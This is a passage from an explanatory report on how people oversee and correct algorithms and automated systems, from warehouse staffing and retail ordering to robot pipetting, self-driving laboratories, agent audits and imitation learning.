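Sometimes no feasible schedule exists, for example because three people have called in sick. The software can report this, but a person has to decide which rule to relax. It helps if the site has limited its hard constraints to requirements such as legal rest periods and safety training. Requests for a free weekend can go into the objective as a penalty, so the software tries to grant them but can still produce a roster if it can't.

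### Alibaba's packers and their boxes

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, uses an algorithm to tell warehouse workers which items to pack, in which order and in which box. The original version was designed to fill each box as fully as possible. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by taking a larger box, and that these departures slowed packing.

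The researchers distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker cannot or does not want to follow the instruction exactly. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, gives the example of an order with many items or awkward shapes. Ten items may in theory fit in a small box, but only in one arrangement, and a packer with a queue of orders has little reason to look for it.

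Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box. A new algorithm changed the instructions for these packages beforehand, often specifying a larger box. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm for two weeks in August and September 2018. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages.

The new algorithm cut the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut the average packing time of targeted packages by 4.5%. The published abstract and the accepted manuscript's abstract give the same rates. A Northwestern University summary gives 30.1% and 24.5%, possibly from an earlier draft, but the reduction is almost the same.

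Packing time is better evidence of improvement than the drop in departures, because a departure disappears from the records if the algorithm simply recommends the large box that the worker would have taken anyway. The time saving is smaller across the whole warehouse, however. If workers still departed from about 5.8% of all instructions, targeted packages can't have made up more than about a fifth of the total (5.8/29.5). A saving of 4.5% on a fifth of the packages is 0.9% overall, assuming that they take about as long to pack as the others. That can still be worth a lot at Alibaba's scale, and Miller reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

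Recommending a larger box wastes cardboard if the worker would have used the smaller one. Suppose the larger box costs $0.02 more, and switching to it from the smaller one wastes $0.06 of the worker's time. If q is the chance of a switch, changing the instruction saves an average of 0.06q and costs an average of 0.02(1 − q), so it saves money overall when q is above 25%. The prediction has to be fairly good, because changing the instruction for every package would cost far more than it saved.

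This remedy suits complexity deviations but does less for information deviations, where the worker may have noticed that an item's recorded size is wrong. Predicting that workers will keep changing the box for that item would speed up packing, but someone should also measure the item.

### Legal cases in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, by contrast, tested taking managers out of case assignment. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment with 95 legal analysts and 1,405 cases against companies. The agency wanted all the cases finished by 31 December 2023. Managers chose the cases for 39 analysts, and an algorithm chose them for the other 56.

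The algorithm solved a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size. Here the bag was an analyst's working time, and the items were cases, which took up time according to their complexity. The algorithm also accounted for legal deadlines and spread the work evenly. The agency generated a hundred allocations and used the one with the highest projected productivity.

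Analysts finished 44.1% of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8% when the algorithm did. After adjusting for differences in cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm lowered timely completion by 5 percentage points. The evidence is moderate, with a 95% range from a loss of about 10 points to roughly no effect. Without the adjustments, the estimated loss is 4.3 points and even less certain. The agency also dropped seven of the managers' 46 lists before the work began, but only two of the algorithm's 58, which could have made the groups less comparable.

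In both groups, the plan was feasible but far from realistic. Every completion date the algorithm suggested fell before the end of the year, but analysts finished only 40% of all the cases by then. The assumed working times must have been much too short, or the analysts must have had much less time than the agency expected.

Managers seem to have done better because of how they matched cases to analysts. When managers assigned the work, cases given to analysts with above-average experience were about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex, while the algorithm's lists showed hardly any such pattern. The estimated loss from using the algorithm was about 9.5 points on complex cases and less than 1 point on simple ones. That contrast is also statistically weak, and a related test in the same paper found no significant difference.

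Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to knowledge that is hard to put in a database, such as who writes well or copes with deadlines. The managers worked with the analysts every day, while the agency ran the algorithm before it had hired 34 of the people who would receive its lists. But the study measured matching by years of legal experience, which the agency had on record. An algorithm that used this figure might have recovered much of the loss, at least if the agency had waited until it knew who the analysts were.

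The managers also had an easier job than usual because they had fewer analysts to consider. The experiment therefore shows little about how well they would have assigned the whole backlog, or how a system would perform if the algorithm proposed lists that managers could change.

Showing analysts the algorithm's suggested completion dates did help, raising timely completion by about 4 points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. Some of this increase may simply reflect analysts doing the dated cases first and delaying the others.

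In Peru, the algorithm did no better in teams where managers had shared out work unequally, which suggests that its even allocation did not help by making work fairer. WashU Olin (2021), however, describes an experiment in which workers' sense of fairness did differ. The same algorithm chose picking tasks for 50 Alibaba workers, but half got their tasks from a machine and half from a person who was secretly following the algorithm. The machine group thought the process fairer and picked 17–19% more efficiently. The Alibaba tasks were simple, so it probably mattered less than in Peru who got which one.

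### Shop managers and automatic orders

Supermarkets provide older evidence about information that people have and software lacks. Many use a replenishment system that proposes how much of each product to order, and the shop manager can change the proposal.

*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010) examined orders for 19,417 combinations of product and shop and found that managers moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The managers knew how much work it took to unpack a delivery and that fuller shelves could increase sales, but the automated ordering system accounted for neither. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with similar stock levels.

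Managers can also misread sales figures. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes managers who order less than the system proposes after a product has run out, which makes it run out again. The cause is censorship bias, the mistake of treating recorded sales as demand when an empty shelf has cut sales short. If 40 customers want a yoghurt and the shop has 25, the till records 25 sales, so a manager may think an order for 40 is too high. The study found that blocking these reductions would prevent some of the shortages with a reasonable increase in stock. Managers could still make other changes, including moving work to quieter days.

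Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, ran a field experiment comparing shops with and without recommendations. The recommendations improved service levels by 2.9% without extra stock and saved managers time. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) tested managers' right to reject a data-driven tool's recommendations at a car-parts retailer, and found that their overrides significantly reduced profit. A company could therefore reasonably introduce recommendations and still restrict overrides.

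People may override software most often when they have least to add. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a research talk, reports that managers followed an algorithm's recommendations least when it was most precise and most when it was least precise, probably because they trusted themselves with easy products and turned to the software when demand was hard to predict. This is almost the reverse of the deference that makes inspectors miss defects, so a site should not assume its staff will err in one particular direction.

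### Amazon's staffing software

In July 2026 Business Insider reported, citing internal documents and Slack messages, that some Amazon managers were bypassing software that decides where warehouse staff should work. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing about every three minutes and proposes moving people from overstaffed areas to busier ones. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. Amazon says those figures are inaccurate and came from hypothetical models.

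The fullest summary of the managers' complaints is IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). Managers said that the software overreacted to short dips in the number of packages, took people away from urgent work and prevented managers from reassigning idle staff. One blamed it for packages that repeatedly circled the building instead of being processed the first time. Another asked whether it took into account that a tall, heavily built man was better at some physical work than a small woman of 67.

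The complaint about short dips is plausible. If an area receives an average of 30 packages every three minutes and arrivals are random, the count will fall to 20 or fewer in about 3.5% of three-minute periods, or five or six times in an eight-hour shift, even though demand hasn't changed. Software that moved people after each dip would cause a lot of pointless walking. Averaging over 15 minutes would remove nearly all these false signals, but the software would respond more slowly to real changes in demand.

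Managers had mixed motives. Some wanted to keep people in their area to protect its productivity, and the documents describe overstaffing, edited time records that hid hours, and the use of loopholes. A manager may also know exactly how busy one area is without knowing that another is short of people. The software accounts for more of the building, so an override that helps one area can still harm the building as a whole.

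Amazon's documents treat the overrides mainly as a reason for stricter control. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document that calls enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism" and hard enforcement the end goal for 2026. Amazon plans to limit how far managers may depart from the software and to count fewer manual changes as a success. During an early test, a manager asked for enforcement to be switched off, and a product manager switched it off within minutes.

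Amazon said the story's premise was wrong. It said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It also said the quotations came from an early planning document and the complaints from a few managers in a channel meant for feedback. Both accounts may be accurate, since Amazon's reply describes the pilot and the documents describe a plan.

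One argument in the documents is that Amazon cannot measure the algorithm's accuracy unless people follow it. This is partly right, since nobody sees how a rejected plan would have worked, but it justifies enforcing only some of the plans for a while, not all of them permanently. The number of overrides is also a poor measure of success, because it falls whether the software improves or managers stop reporting real problems.

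### A procedure for overrides

A site needs to learn which overrides help without making it hard for managers to deal with an emergency. Four rules would achieve most of this.

A manager should record the reason for an override when making it. A short list of reasons with room for one line of detail is enough, because a long form encourages people to choose whatever is at the top.

| Reason | Example | When the override ends | Who follows it up |
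|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | A packing station is broken | When the station works again | Whoever maintains the data |
| Missing rule | A worker has not been trained on a new machine | When someone has added the rule | Scheduling team |
| Different priority | Urgent orders must leave by eight | After the lorry leaves | Site manager |
| Impractical instruction | The plan moves someone four times in an hour | End of the shift | Scheduling team |
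| Judgement | "It always gets busy after six" | After two hours | Nobody, unless it recurs |

Every override should also have a time limit. Without one, a change made for one evening of glassware orders may still be in force a month later, when most orders are for books. At the end of the limit, the override lapses unless the manager renews it.

The software should keep the rejected schedule so that staff can compare it with what happened. In the staffing example, the manager's plan of three pickers and seven packers outperforms the original when each packer finishes fewer than 30 packages an hour. If the records show that each packer finished 24 an hour, the override raised total output by 24 packages an hour, but if each finished 38, it lowered output by 48. This comparison is easy to make, but the output of the rejected plan is an estimate from the same model that the manager distrusted.

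The site can get better evidence on whether overrides help by keeping the software's schedule for a random sample of override requests. Simply comparing shifts with and without overrides would be misleading, since managers mostly step in when something is already going wrong. Suppose managers make 400 requests and the site withholds the override in a quarter of them. If 92% of the 300 overridden shifts meet their shipping deadline and 85% of the other 100 do, the overrides seem to help by 7 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 7.6 points, so the difference could be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 940 requests.

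The site should exclude from the trial any request that involves safety, health, legal limits on working hours or irreversible harm. Managers should know about the trial beforehand and be able to end a withheld case if conditions change. A bad result from a withheld case should not count against them. The results should cover the whole building, because keeping an extra person in packing may delay the loading bay.

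### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" or monitors and evaluates workers' performance. A program that only matches the number of staff to the number of packages may fall outside this category. A European version of Amazon's software would be much more likely to fall within it if Amazon answered the manager's complaint by giving the software each worker's age, build and speed. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people.

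The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow effective human oversight. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. Enforcing a schedule that nobody can override would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Withholding overrides at random would also be hard to reconcile with it, unless the person responsible for oversight could still override the schedule when necessary.

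The employer must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A shift manager who can see the schedule but needs head office's permission to change it would probably lack that authority. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

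These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including work allocation, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

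## Running laboratory experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment, so an unnoticed error can affect which experiments get done. An experiment goes through four stages, and each needs its own check.

| Stage | Example of an error | Check | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The robot reuses a dirty pipette tip | Compare the program with written rules before the run | Scientist responsible for the protocol |
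| Physical execution | Half the liquid stays in the tip | Camera or scale during the run | Technician |
| Measurement | The instrument has the wrong settings | Known samples and a look at the raw signal | Whoever runs the instrument |
| Interpretation | Software identifies the wrong compound | Experts examine the data separately | Scientists who will rely on the result |

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, argue that a single score does not show where an experiment went wrong. They ask separately whether the laboratory carried out the intended experiment, whether the result changes a belief or the next experiment, and whether the records support the claim. Tests for *Labference* (2026) showed different kinds of failure in a simple weighing task. A robot controlled by a GPT model chose the right standard weight in all ten trials but completed only eight,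 while other systems sometimes successfully moved the wrong weight.

### Checking the protocol before the run

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks for the OT-2, a low-cost pipetting robot that follows protocols written as Python programs. Robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 have pressure sensors that monitor each transfer of liquid, but the OT-2 has none.

One check is to read the program before the run, because a program can run without errors and still ruin the experiment. For example, PCR, a method of copying DNA, usually includes a control tube with no DNA sample, so any copies that appear there are a sign of contamination. If the program tells the robot to use the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then for the control, the robot contaminates the control.

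The researchers wrote 22 rules for common types of experiment. One rule, for example, requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the control. A language model receives the program, the rules and an explanation of the robot's commands. It then lists any violations and the affected wells, the small cups that hold the liquid.

The test set had 24 protocols: 13 with a planted error and 11 that were supposed to be correct. Two of the 11, both official tutorials from the robot's maker, also contained an error. They reused pipette tips during a serial dilution, so leftover liquid could change the concentrations. The adjusted results therefore count 15 faulty protocols and 9 correct ones.

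Setty and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the check flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best models flagged all 15 faulty protocols and one correct one, for a precision of 15/16, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97. With the original labels, three of those flags would have been false alarms, and F1 would have been 0.90. The correction seems justified, but relabelling "correct" protocols that the models flagged can only raise their score. It would be safer for someone to re-examine all 24 without seeing the models' verdicts.

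F1 does not count good protocols that are correctly passed, so an indiscriminate check can score well when errors are common. Flagging all 24 protocols would score 0.77. Simple pattern-matching without a language model missed five errors and scored lower, at 0.74, while GPT-4o without the written rules scored only slightly higher, at 0.79. The 0.97 is clearly better than all three.

The F1 score would be lower in a laboratory where errors are rare. If 5 of 100 protocols were faulty and the check again flagged one in nine of the good ones, it would raise about 11 false alarms along with 5 correct flags, and F1 would fall to just under 0.5. The check would probably still be worthwhile, since a scientist can dismiss a false alarm in minutes and a bad run can waste hours.

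The perfect recall is uncertain, because finding 15 out of 15 errors is compatible with missing up to 18% of such errors. Each planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test shows little about mistakes that no rule covers.

### Watching the pipette

The other check in AEGIS uses a webcam to watch for physical failures. For each well, the webcam photographs the tip before it draws up liquid, while it moves, as it dispenses, and after it lifts away. Software compares these four pictures with pictures of normal transfers. If the four look unusual, a language model that can read images examines them, and only that model can pause the robot.

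The comparison with normal pictures is not reliable enough to stop a run by itself. On recorded transfers, it detected 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. Its F1 score was 0.71, lower than the 0.88 that would result from flagging every well.

The researchers then tested the whole system on a real robot, with five runs for each kind of failure.

| Planted failure | Language model checks unusual wells | Language model checks every well |
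|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5/5 | Not run separately |
| Partial dispense, red dye | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Partial dispense, yellow dye | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Partial dispense, water | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3/5 | 2/5 |

With only five runs, a result of 3/5 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The failure with water is easier to explain, since clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Many laboratory liquids are just as clear, so a site that uses them needs another check, such as weighing the plate or photographing it from above.

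Checking every well raises the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33 and does not always help. The language model sometimes passed a tip that had never drawn up liquid, because the tip looked the same after the dispensing step as one that had emptied normally.

The robot took an average of 13.3 seconds to stop after a failure. Collecting the pictures took about 4 seconds and the language model took about 5.5, and the robot then continued until the next point where it could pause. A robot that uses one tip for several wells might contaminate the next well in that time. The monitor would still show which wells to throw away, but preventing the contamination requires a new tip for each well.

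The system also treats the first six wells of each run as normal and uses them to set its standard. One bad well among the six does little harm, but if the pipette is partly blocked from the start, the system may treat the blockage as normal. It therefore helps for a person to check those six wells.

### When a measurement fails

Software can easily treat a failed measurement as a bad result rather than as missing data. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that sets up and supervises series of experiments while an optimization program chooses most of the conditions. The goal of one series was to find a mixture of ethanol and detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65°. The agent's program recorded every failed evaluation as 180°, which is about as far from the target as the angle can be.

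The program gave a score of 180° to a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The next eight suggestions all had less than 20% ethanol, although the better mixtures turned out to have more. Two later measurements failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, and the program scored them as 180° too. The experimenter traced those failures to a lamp that had shifted slightly behind the droplet. When the agent reviewed the results, it identified the 180° scores as misleading and proposed retrying failed measurements up to twice, then leaving them out if they still failed.

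Another series of experiments was meant to increase the yield of a chemical reaction. A yield of zero could mean that the reaction had failed or that the instrument had not detected the product. The agent therefore had a rule to halt the series after five consecutive results with zero yield or no detectable peak, because a run that long suggested an instrument fault. A person would then have to find the cause.

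This rule stops healthy series more often when real zeros are common. The agent's series had 2 zeros in 23 experiments, so five in a row would almost certainly mean a fault. An earlier series that people directed on the same equipment had 27 zeros in 50 experiments. If those zeros were real and independent of each other, the rule would stop a series like that about two-thirds of the time even when nothing was wrong.

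The rule is also slow, because results arrived only about once an hour. Early in the series, the operator noticed that the agent's requests left the instrument on its default setting, which detects hydrogen, although the product had to be measured through its fluorine. Waiting for five zeros instead could have wasted about five hours.

A separate rule requires a technician to log in locally before chemistry begins and certify that the vials are where the software expects them. The agent cannot give this approval itself. A laboratory could reasonably require the same sign-off before restarting after repeated faults, so that someone takes responsibility for having inspected the equipment.

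### Repairing a fault by remote control

Some faults need hands rather than a new setting. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, tested whether people could repair them by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that they push, pull and twist. The study simulated three faults:

- A transfer stopped halfway, and the operator had to finish moving a vial to another holder.
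- A vial holder was missing, and the operator had to find it and put it in place.
- The robot had dropped a vial, and the operator had to tilt the arm, pick the vial up and deliver it.

Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts. One version of the controller put all six directions of movement on the knob. The other moved two of the tilting motions to separate keys to make accidental tilting of the arm less likely.

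| Result | Everything on the knob | Some tilting on separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Average time for a successful repair | | 25.6 seconds shorter |

The evidence for the time saving is fairly good for such a small study. The p-value of 0.031 is the lowest this test can give with six people, so all six were faster with the separate keys. The difference in success rate could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points with about 43 attempts per controller. The published gains of 15, 6 and 22% for the three faults are also hard to reconcile with an overall gain of 9.9 points.

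Practice seems to matter at least as much as the controller. In another study, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half succeeded in their first two attempts, but all eight succeeded on the sixth. Laboratories should therefore train remote operators in advance, preferably with empty vials.

Even with the better controller, about one repair in five failed, for example because the arm hit something or reached too far. If the vial holds the last of a sample, it may be safer to send someone to the bench. The faults were simple, and the operators knew what to do. In a real laboratory, somebody first has to work out what went wrong. Returning a dropped vial to its holder does not show that its contents are still usable, so the sample should be recorded as suspect.

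### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

An automated laboratory can misinterpret a result even when every physical step works. The A-Lab in Berkeley mixes and heats powders, then tries to identify the product. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

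The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, which produces a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models proposed which compounds were in each powder, and an automated fitting program checked how well the patterns calculated for those compounds matched the measured one.

This was difficult because the A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets and relied on patterns simulated from computed structures. Different compounds can also have very similar patterns, and many of the powders were mixtures. Hospital software that releases test results automatically can compare them with a normal range, but no such range exists for a compound the laboratory has never made.

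After publication, other scientists questioned whether diffraction had identified the compounds unambiguously and whether they were new. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the patterns by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. The manual analysis confirmed 36 of the 40, but diffraction alone could not establish whether the other four compounds were present. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%.

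The team also explained that "novel" had been meant as new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science.

The automated analysis agreed with the manual one on 90% of the reported successes, so the correction does not show that it was useless. The correction also does not rule out that the other four compounds were present, and a different kind of measurement might settle the question. But "confirmed" is a modest standard here. It means that the measured pattern could be explained satisfactorily only if the target was present. Many of the samples also contained prominent by-products.

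Corrections can spread slowly. A one-line summary on the corrected article still gives the uncorrected figure of 41 of 58, and Setty and colleagues repeat it in 2026 as an example of how a run can be completed without the experiment succeeding.

### Two experts for every scan

The A-Lab's later work includes much more human checking. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,035 reactions between pairs of common ingredients, with 1,351 diffraction scans. Software proposed an interpretation of each scan, and researchers redid the analysis by hand when they thought the software's interpretation was wrong.

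Two experts then separately scored how well the interpretation fitted each scan. A score of 1 meant an excellent fit, 2 meant small discrepancies, and 3 meant that at least one large component was missing or much of the pattern remained unexplained. If the experts disagreed, a third decided the score. The published data include the scores, and Walters and colleagues advise users who include the worst fits in quantitative work to say so.

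Having two experts judge every scan would be slow but feasible. At three minutes per judgement, they would need about 135 hours in total for 1,351 scans, less than the roughly 180 hours the diffraction instrument needs at eight minutes a scan.

The experts worked independently of each other, but they were all judging an interpretation the software had already produced. Like inspectors who see a machine's marks, they may have been too ready to accept it. A laboratory could test for this by having experts interpret a random sample of scans from the raw data alone. It also needs a rule for the rare case when three experts give three different scores, since the published procedure depends on two of them agreeing.

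### Goals that changed during the run

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments whose goals changed along the way, whereas the A-Lab had a list of targets before it started. The experiments used a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents to map how tiny rods and other particles were packed in thin films. A lead agent divided the work among specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, set up the program that chose the next measurement, and reported results.

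Over three sessions with more than 50 active hours, the scientist asked for 23 changes to the running experiment. When the goal changed from finding the strongest signal to finding the edge of a region, the first measurement under the new plan came 21 minutes later. The median delay for all 23 changes was 22 minutes.

The agents had a wider range of tasks and permitted actions than a pipetting robot that follows a fixed protocol. They wrote and repeatedly edited the programs that ran the experiment. They also had some influence over goals, although the scientist set the main ones. The agents proposed about 80% of the ideas recorded in the three sessions and made 62–69% of the decisions.

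The agents' autonomy was otherwise narrow. They worked on one instrument, and the scientist guided them throughout. The scientist could disconnect them by closing a single program, and limits on the motors were the main protection against unsafe movement. A site that copies this arrangement should prevent agents that can edit control programs from changing those limits.

### Who found the errors

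Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents and used AI to trace 392 corrections. The table combines the three sessions.

| | Introduced the error | Caught it | Reported the fix in a later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Lead agent | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) | 74 (19%) |
| Specialist agents | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) | 70 (18%) |

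No message introduced the other 36 errors. Many corrections do not appear in the last column because only a mistaken belief had to change, or because the message that pointed out the error also reported the fix.

The scientist caught far fewer errors than the agents but often noticed problems that they missed. For example, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. But the scientist saw on the map that the points were still on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent had checked the setting but not the spacing of the points, much like the robot test that relied on the command to open the gripper.

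The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors, which included a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. People and agents can therefore catch each other's mistakes, at least when the agents can access files and calibration data that contradict a mistaken instruction.

The table includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the whole team missed, or whether the scientist would have caught more by looking at different plots. Planting a few known errors, as factories do with defective parts, would give some idea of how many errors go unnoticed.

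### How far to trust the audit

The audit needs checking because an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the labelling. An older Claude model had run the experiments, so the two could overlook the same problems. Luthra and colleagues asked two GPT models and human annotators to check samples of the work. They focused particularly on chains, which link an error to whoever introduced, caught and fixed it, or a decision to the ideas and evidence behind it.

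The GPT models confirmed 79–94% of the chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62–86%. One wrong link or wrongly credited participant was enough to reject a whole chain. The lower human figures suggest that agreement between AI models overstates the audit's accuracy, though the annotator checked only 34 randomly chosen chains and those around two important changes to the experiment.

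The finding that most corrections involved more than one participant seems reasonably reliable. The share was 59–68% across the three sessions, and 58–70% when the researchers counted only chains that both GPT models had confirmed. Small differences between participants are much less certain. In the third session, for instance, the scientist caught 18% of all errors and the lead agent caught 22% that others had introduced, a difference that a few wrong labels could erase.

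Labels that depend on judgement are weaker still. In a sample of ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, the audit classed 90% of messages as involving interpretation, while two human annotators put the share at 65% and 49%. The headline result that 61–67% of all messages involved interpretation therefore depends heavily on how strictly the labeller reads the definition. A person would also have to read some complete stretches of the transcripts to estimate how many errors the audit missed, because checking the chains it found does not reveal them.

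## Learning from corrections and changing the limits

If staff record what happened each time they correct a machine, the site can prevent similar errors. A long series of good results may also justify giving the machine more to do.

### What to record

Suppose a picking robot lifts two envelopes that are stuck together, and a worker puts one back. A useful record might look like this.

| Field | Example |
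|---|---|
| Versions | Model 12, gripper B, limits sheet 7 |
| What the machine sensed | Images from ten seconds before the intervention; one envelope detected; 2% estimated chance of error |
| What it was about to do | Put one envelope on mobile robot 9 |
| Who noticed | A worker, without an alarm |
| What the person did | Stopped the arm and put the second envelope back |
| Reason | A torn label had glued the envelopes together |
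| Final result | Both envelopes reached the right destination |

Unless the system's intended action is recorded, nobody can tell whether the worker prevented an error or interrupted a good attempt. Someone has to add the final result later, because a correction can also be wrong.

The images should start well before the person steps in. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated robot. They tended to take over after progress had stalled for a while, so the original mistake may come some time before they do.

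Workers can fill in most of the fields with a click. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), annotators used buttons and sliders to mark whether a robot's attempt failed, and if so when, at which step and how. They also drew arrows on the video to show what the robot should have done. A language model then drafted the explanation, and a person checked it. The list of reasons should include "unknown", because workers in a hurry will otherwise guess.

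### Repairing the case, the procedure, the equipment or the model

| Repair | When the stuck envelopes call for it |
|---|---|
| Case | Always: someone has to separate them |
| Procedure | Nobody has told the loading staff to remove torn labels |
| Equipment | The scale that should notice a double pick has drifted |
| Model | The scale and labels are fine, but the model still takes two envelopes for one |

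Retraining the model after every correction can make it worse, even though corrections are convenient training data. Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* describes a worn suction cup that causes repeated failed picks. Retraining on those failures could teach the model to avoid items that it would pick easily with a new cup.

Comparing machines helps to find the cause of failures. If ten robots doing the same work have 20 failed picks between them, an average of two each, a robot with nine of them probably has a worn part. If all ten fail on the same new package, the model or the procedure is a more likely cause. Retraining the model doesn't fix a worn part, and it would also have done little for Amazon's Eluna, whose developers traced most of its remaining errors to gaps in written procedures and poor data.

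### How a robot learns from corrections

The simplest way to teach a robot is imitation. People demonstrate a task, and software learns to choose the action that a person chose in each situation. But skilled people rarely make mistakes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover from one. After one small mistake, the robot may face a situation that nobody demonstrated, make another mistake and move further from the situations it learned from.

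Suppose a task has T steps, and the robot has a chance ε of making a mistake at each step while the situation is familiar. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is about Tε. If the robot never recovers, the mistake spoils about half the steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps is about T²ε/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general limit for plain imitation, where each step can cost at most 1:

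extra cost ≤ T²ε.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. A person demonstrates the task, and the software learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. The robot performs the task and records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. A person labels each situation with the right action.
4. The software retrains on all the data collected so far.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the version that does best in a separate test.

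The robot now has examples of what to do after its own mistakes. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost of finishing the task, the extra cost after enough rounds is at most about

uTε,

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches. This grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

Suppose ε is 0.1%. With plain imitation and no recovery, a 100-step task has about 5 bad steps on average and a 200-step task has about 19. If the robot can recover from each mistake in three steps, the averages are 0.3 and 0.6.

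DAgger's advantage over plain imitation depends on whether the robot can recover from its mistakes. If it drops a glass at step 10, nothing it does later will help. In that case u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than plain imitation's. ε may also differ between the two limits, because the situations that follow a mistake are often harder.

Labelling is awkward for robot arms because it is hard to say how you would move an arm without moving it. In a later variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, and the software imitates what the person does. This is much easier for the person, but the software now gets labels only for situations in which someone saw a reason to step in.

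### Recent results with robots

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared HG-DAgger with a reinforcement learning method, which also uses the robots' own successes and failures to work out which actions tend to lead to success. Sixteen two-armed robots worked on four shop tasks, such as restocking a freezer, and four longer tasks, such as brewing tea. The robots collected new experience for four hours with each method, or about 60 robot-hours, and people took over when necessary.

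| Average score (1 is perfect) | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger | New method, old data only | New method, with new experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Long tasks | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Brewing tea (one of the long tasks) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| All eight | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

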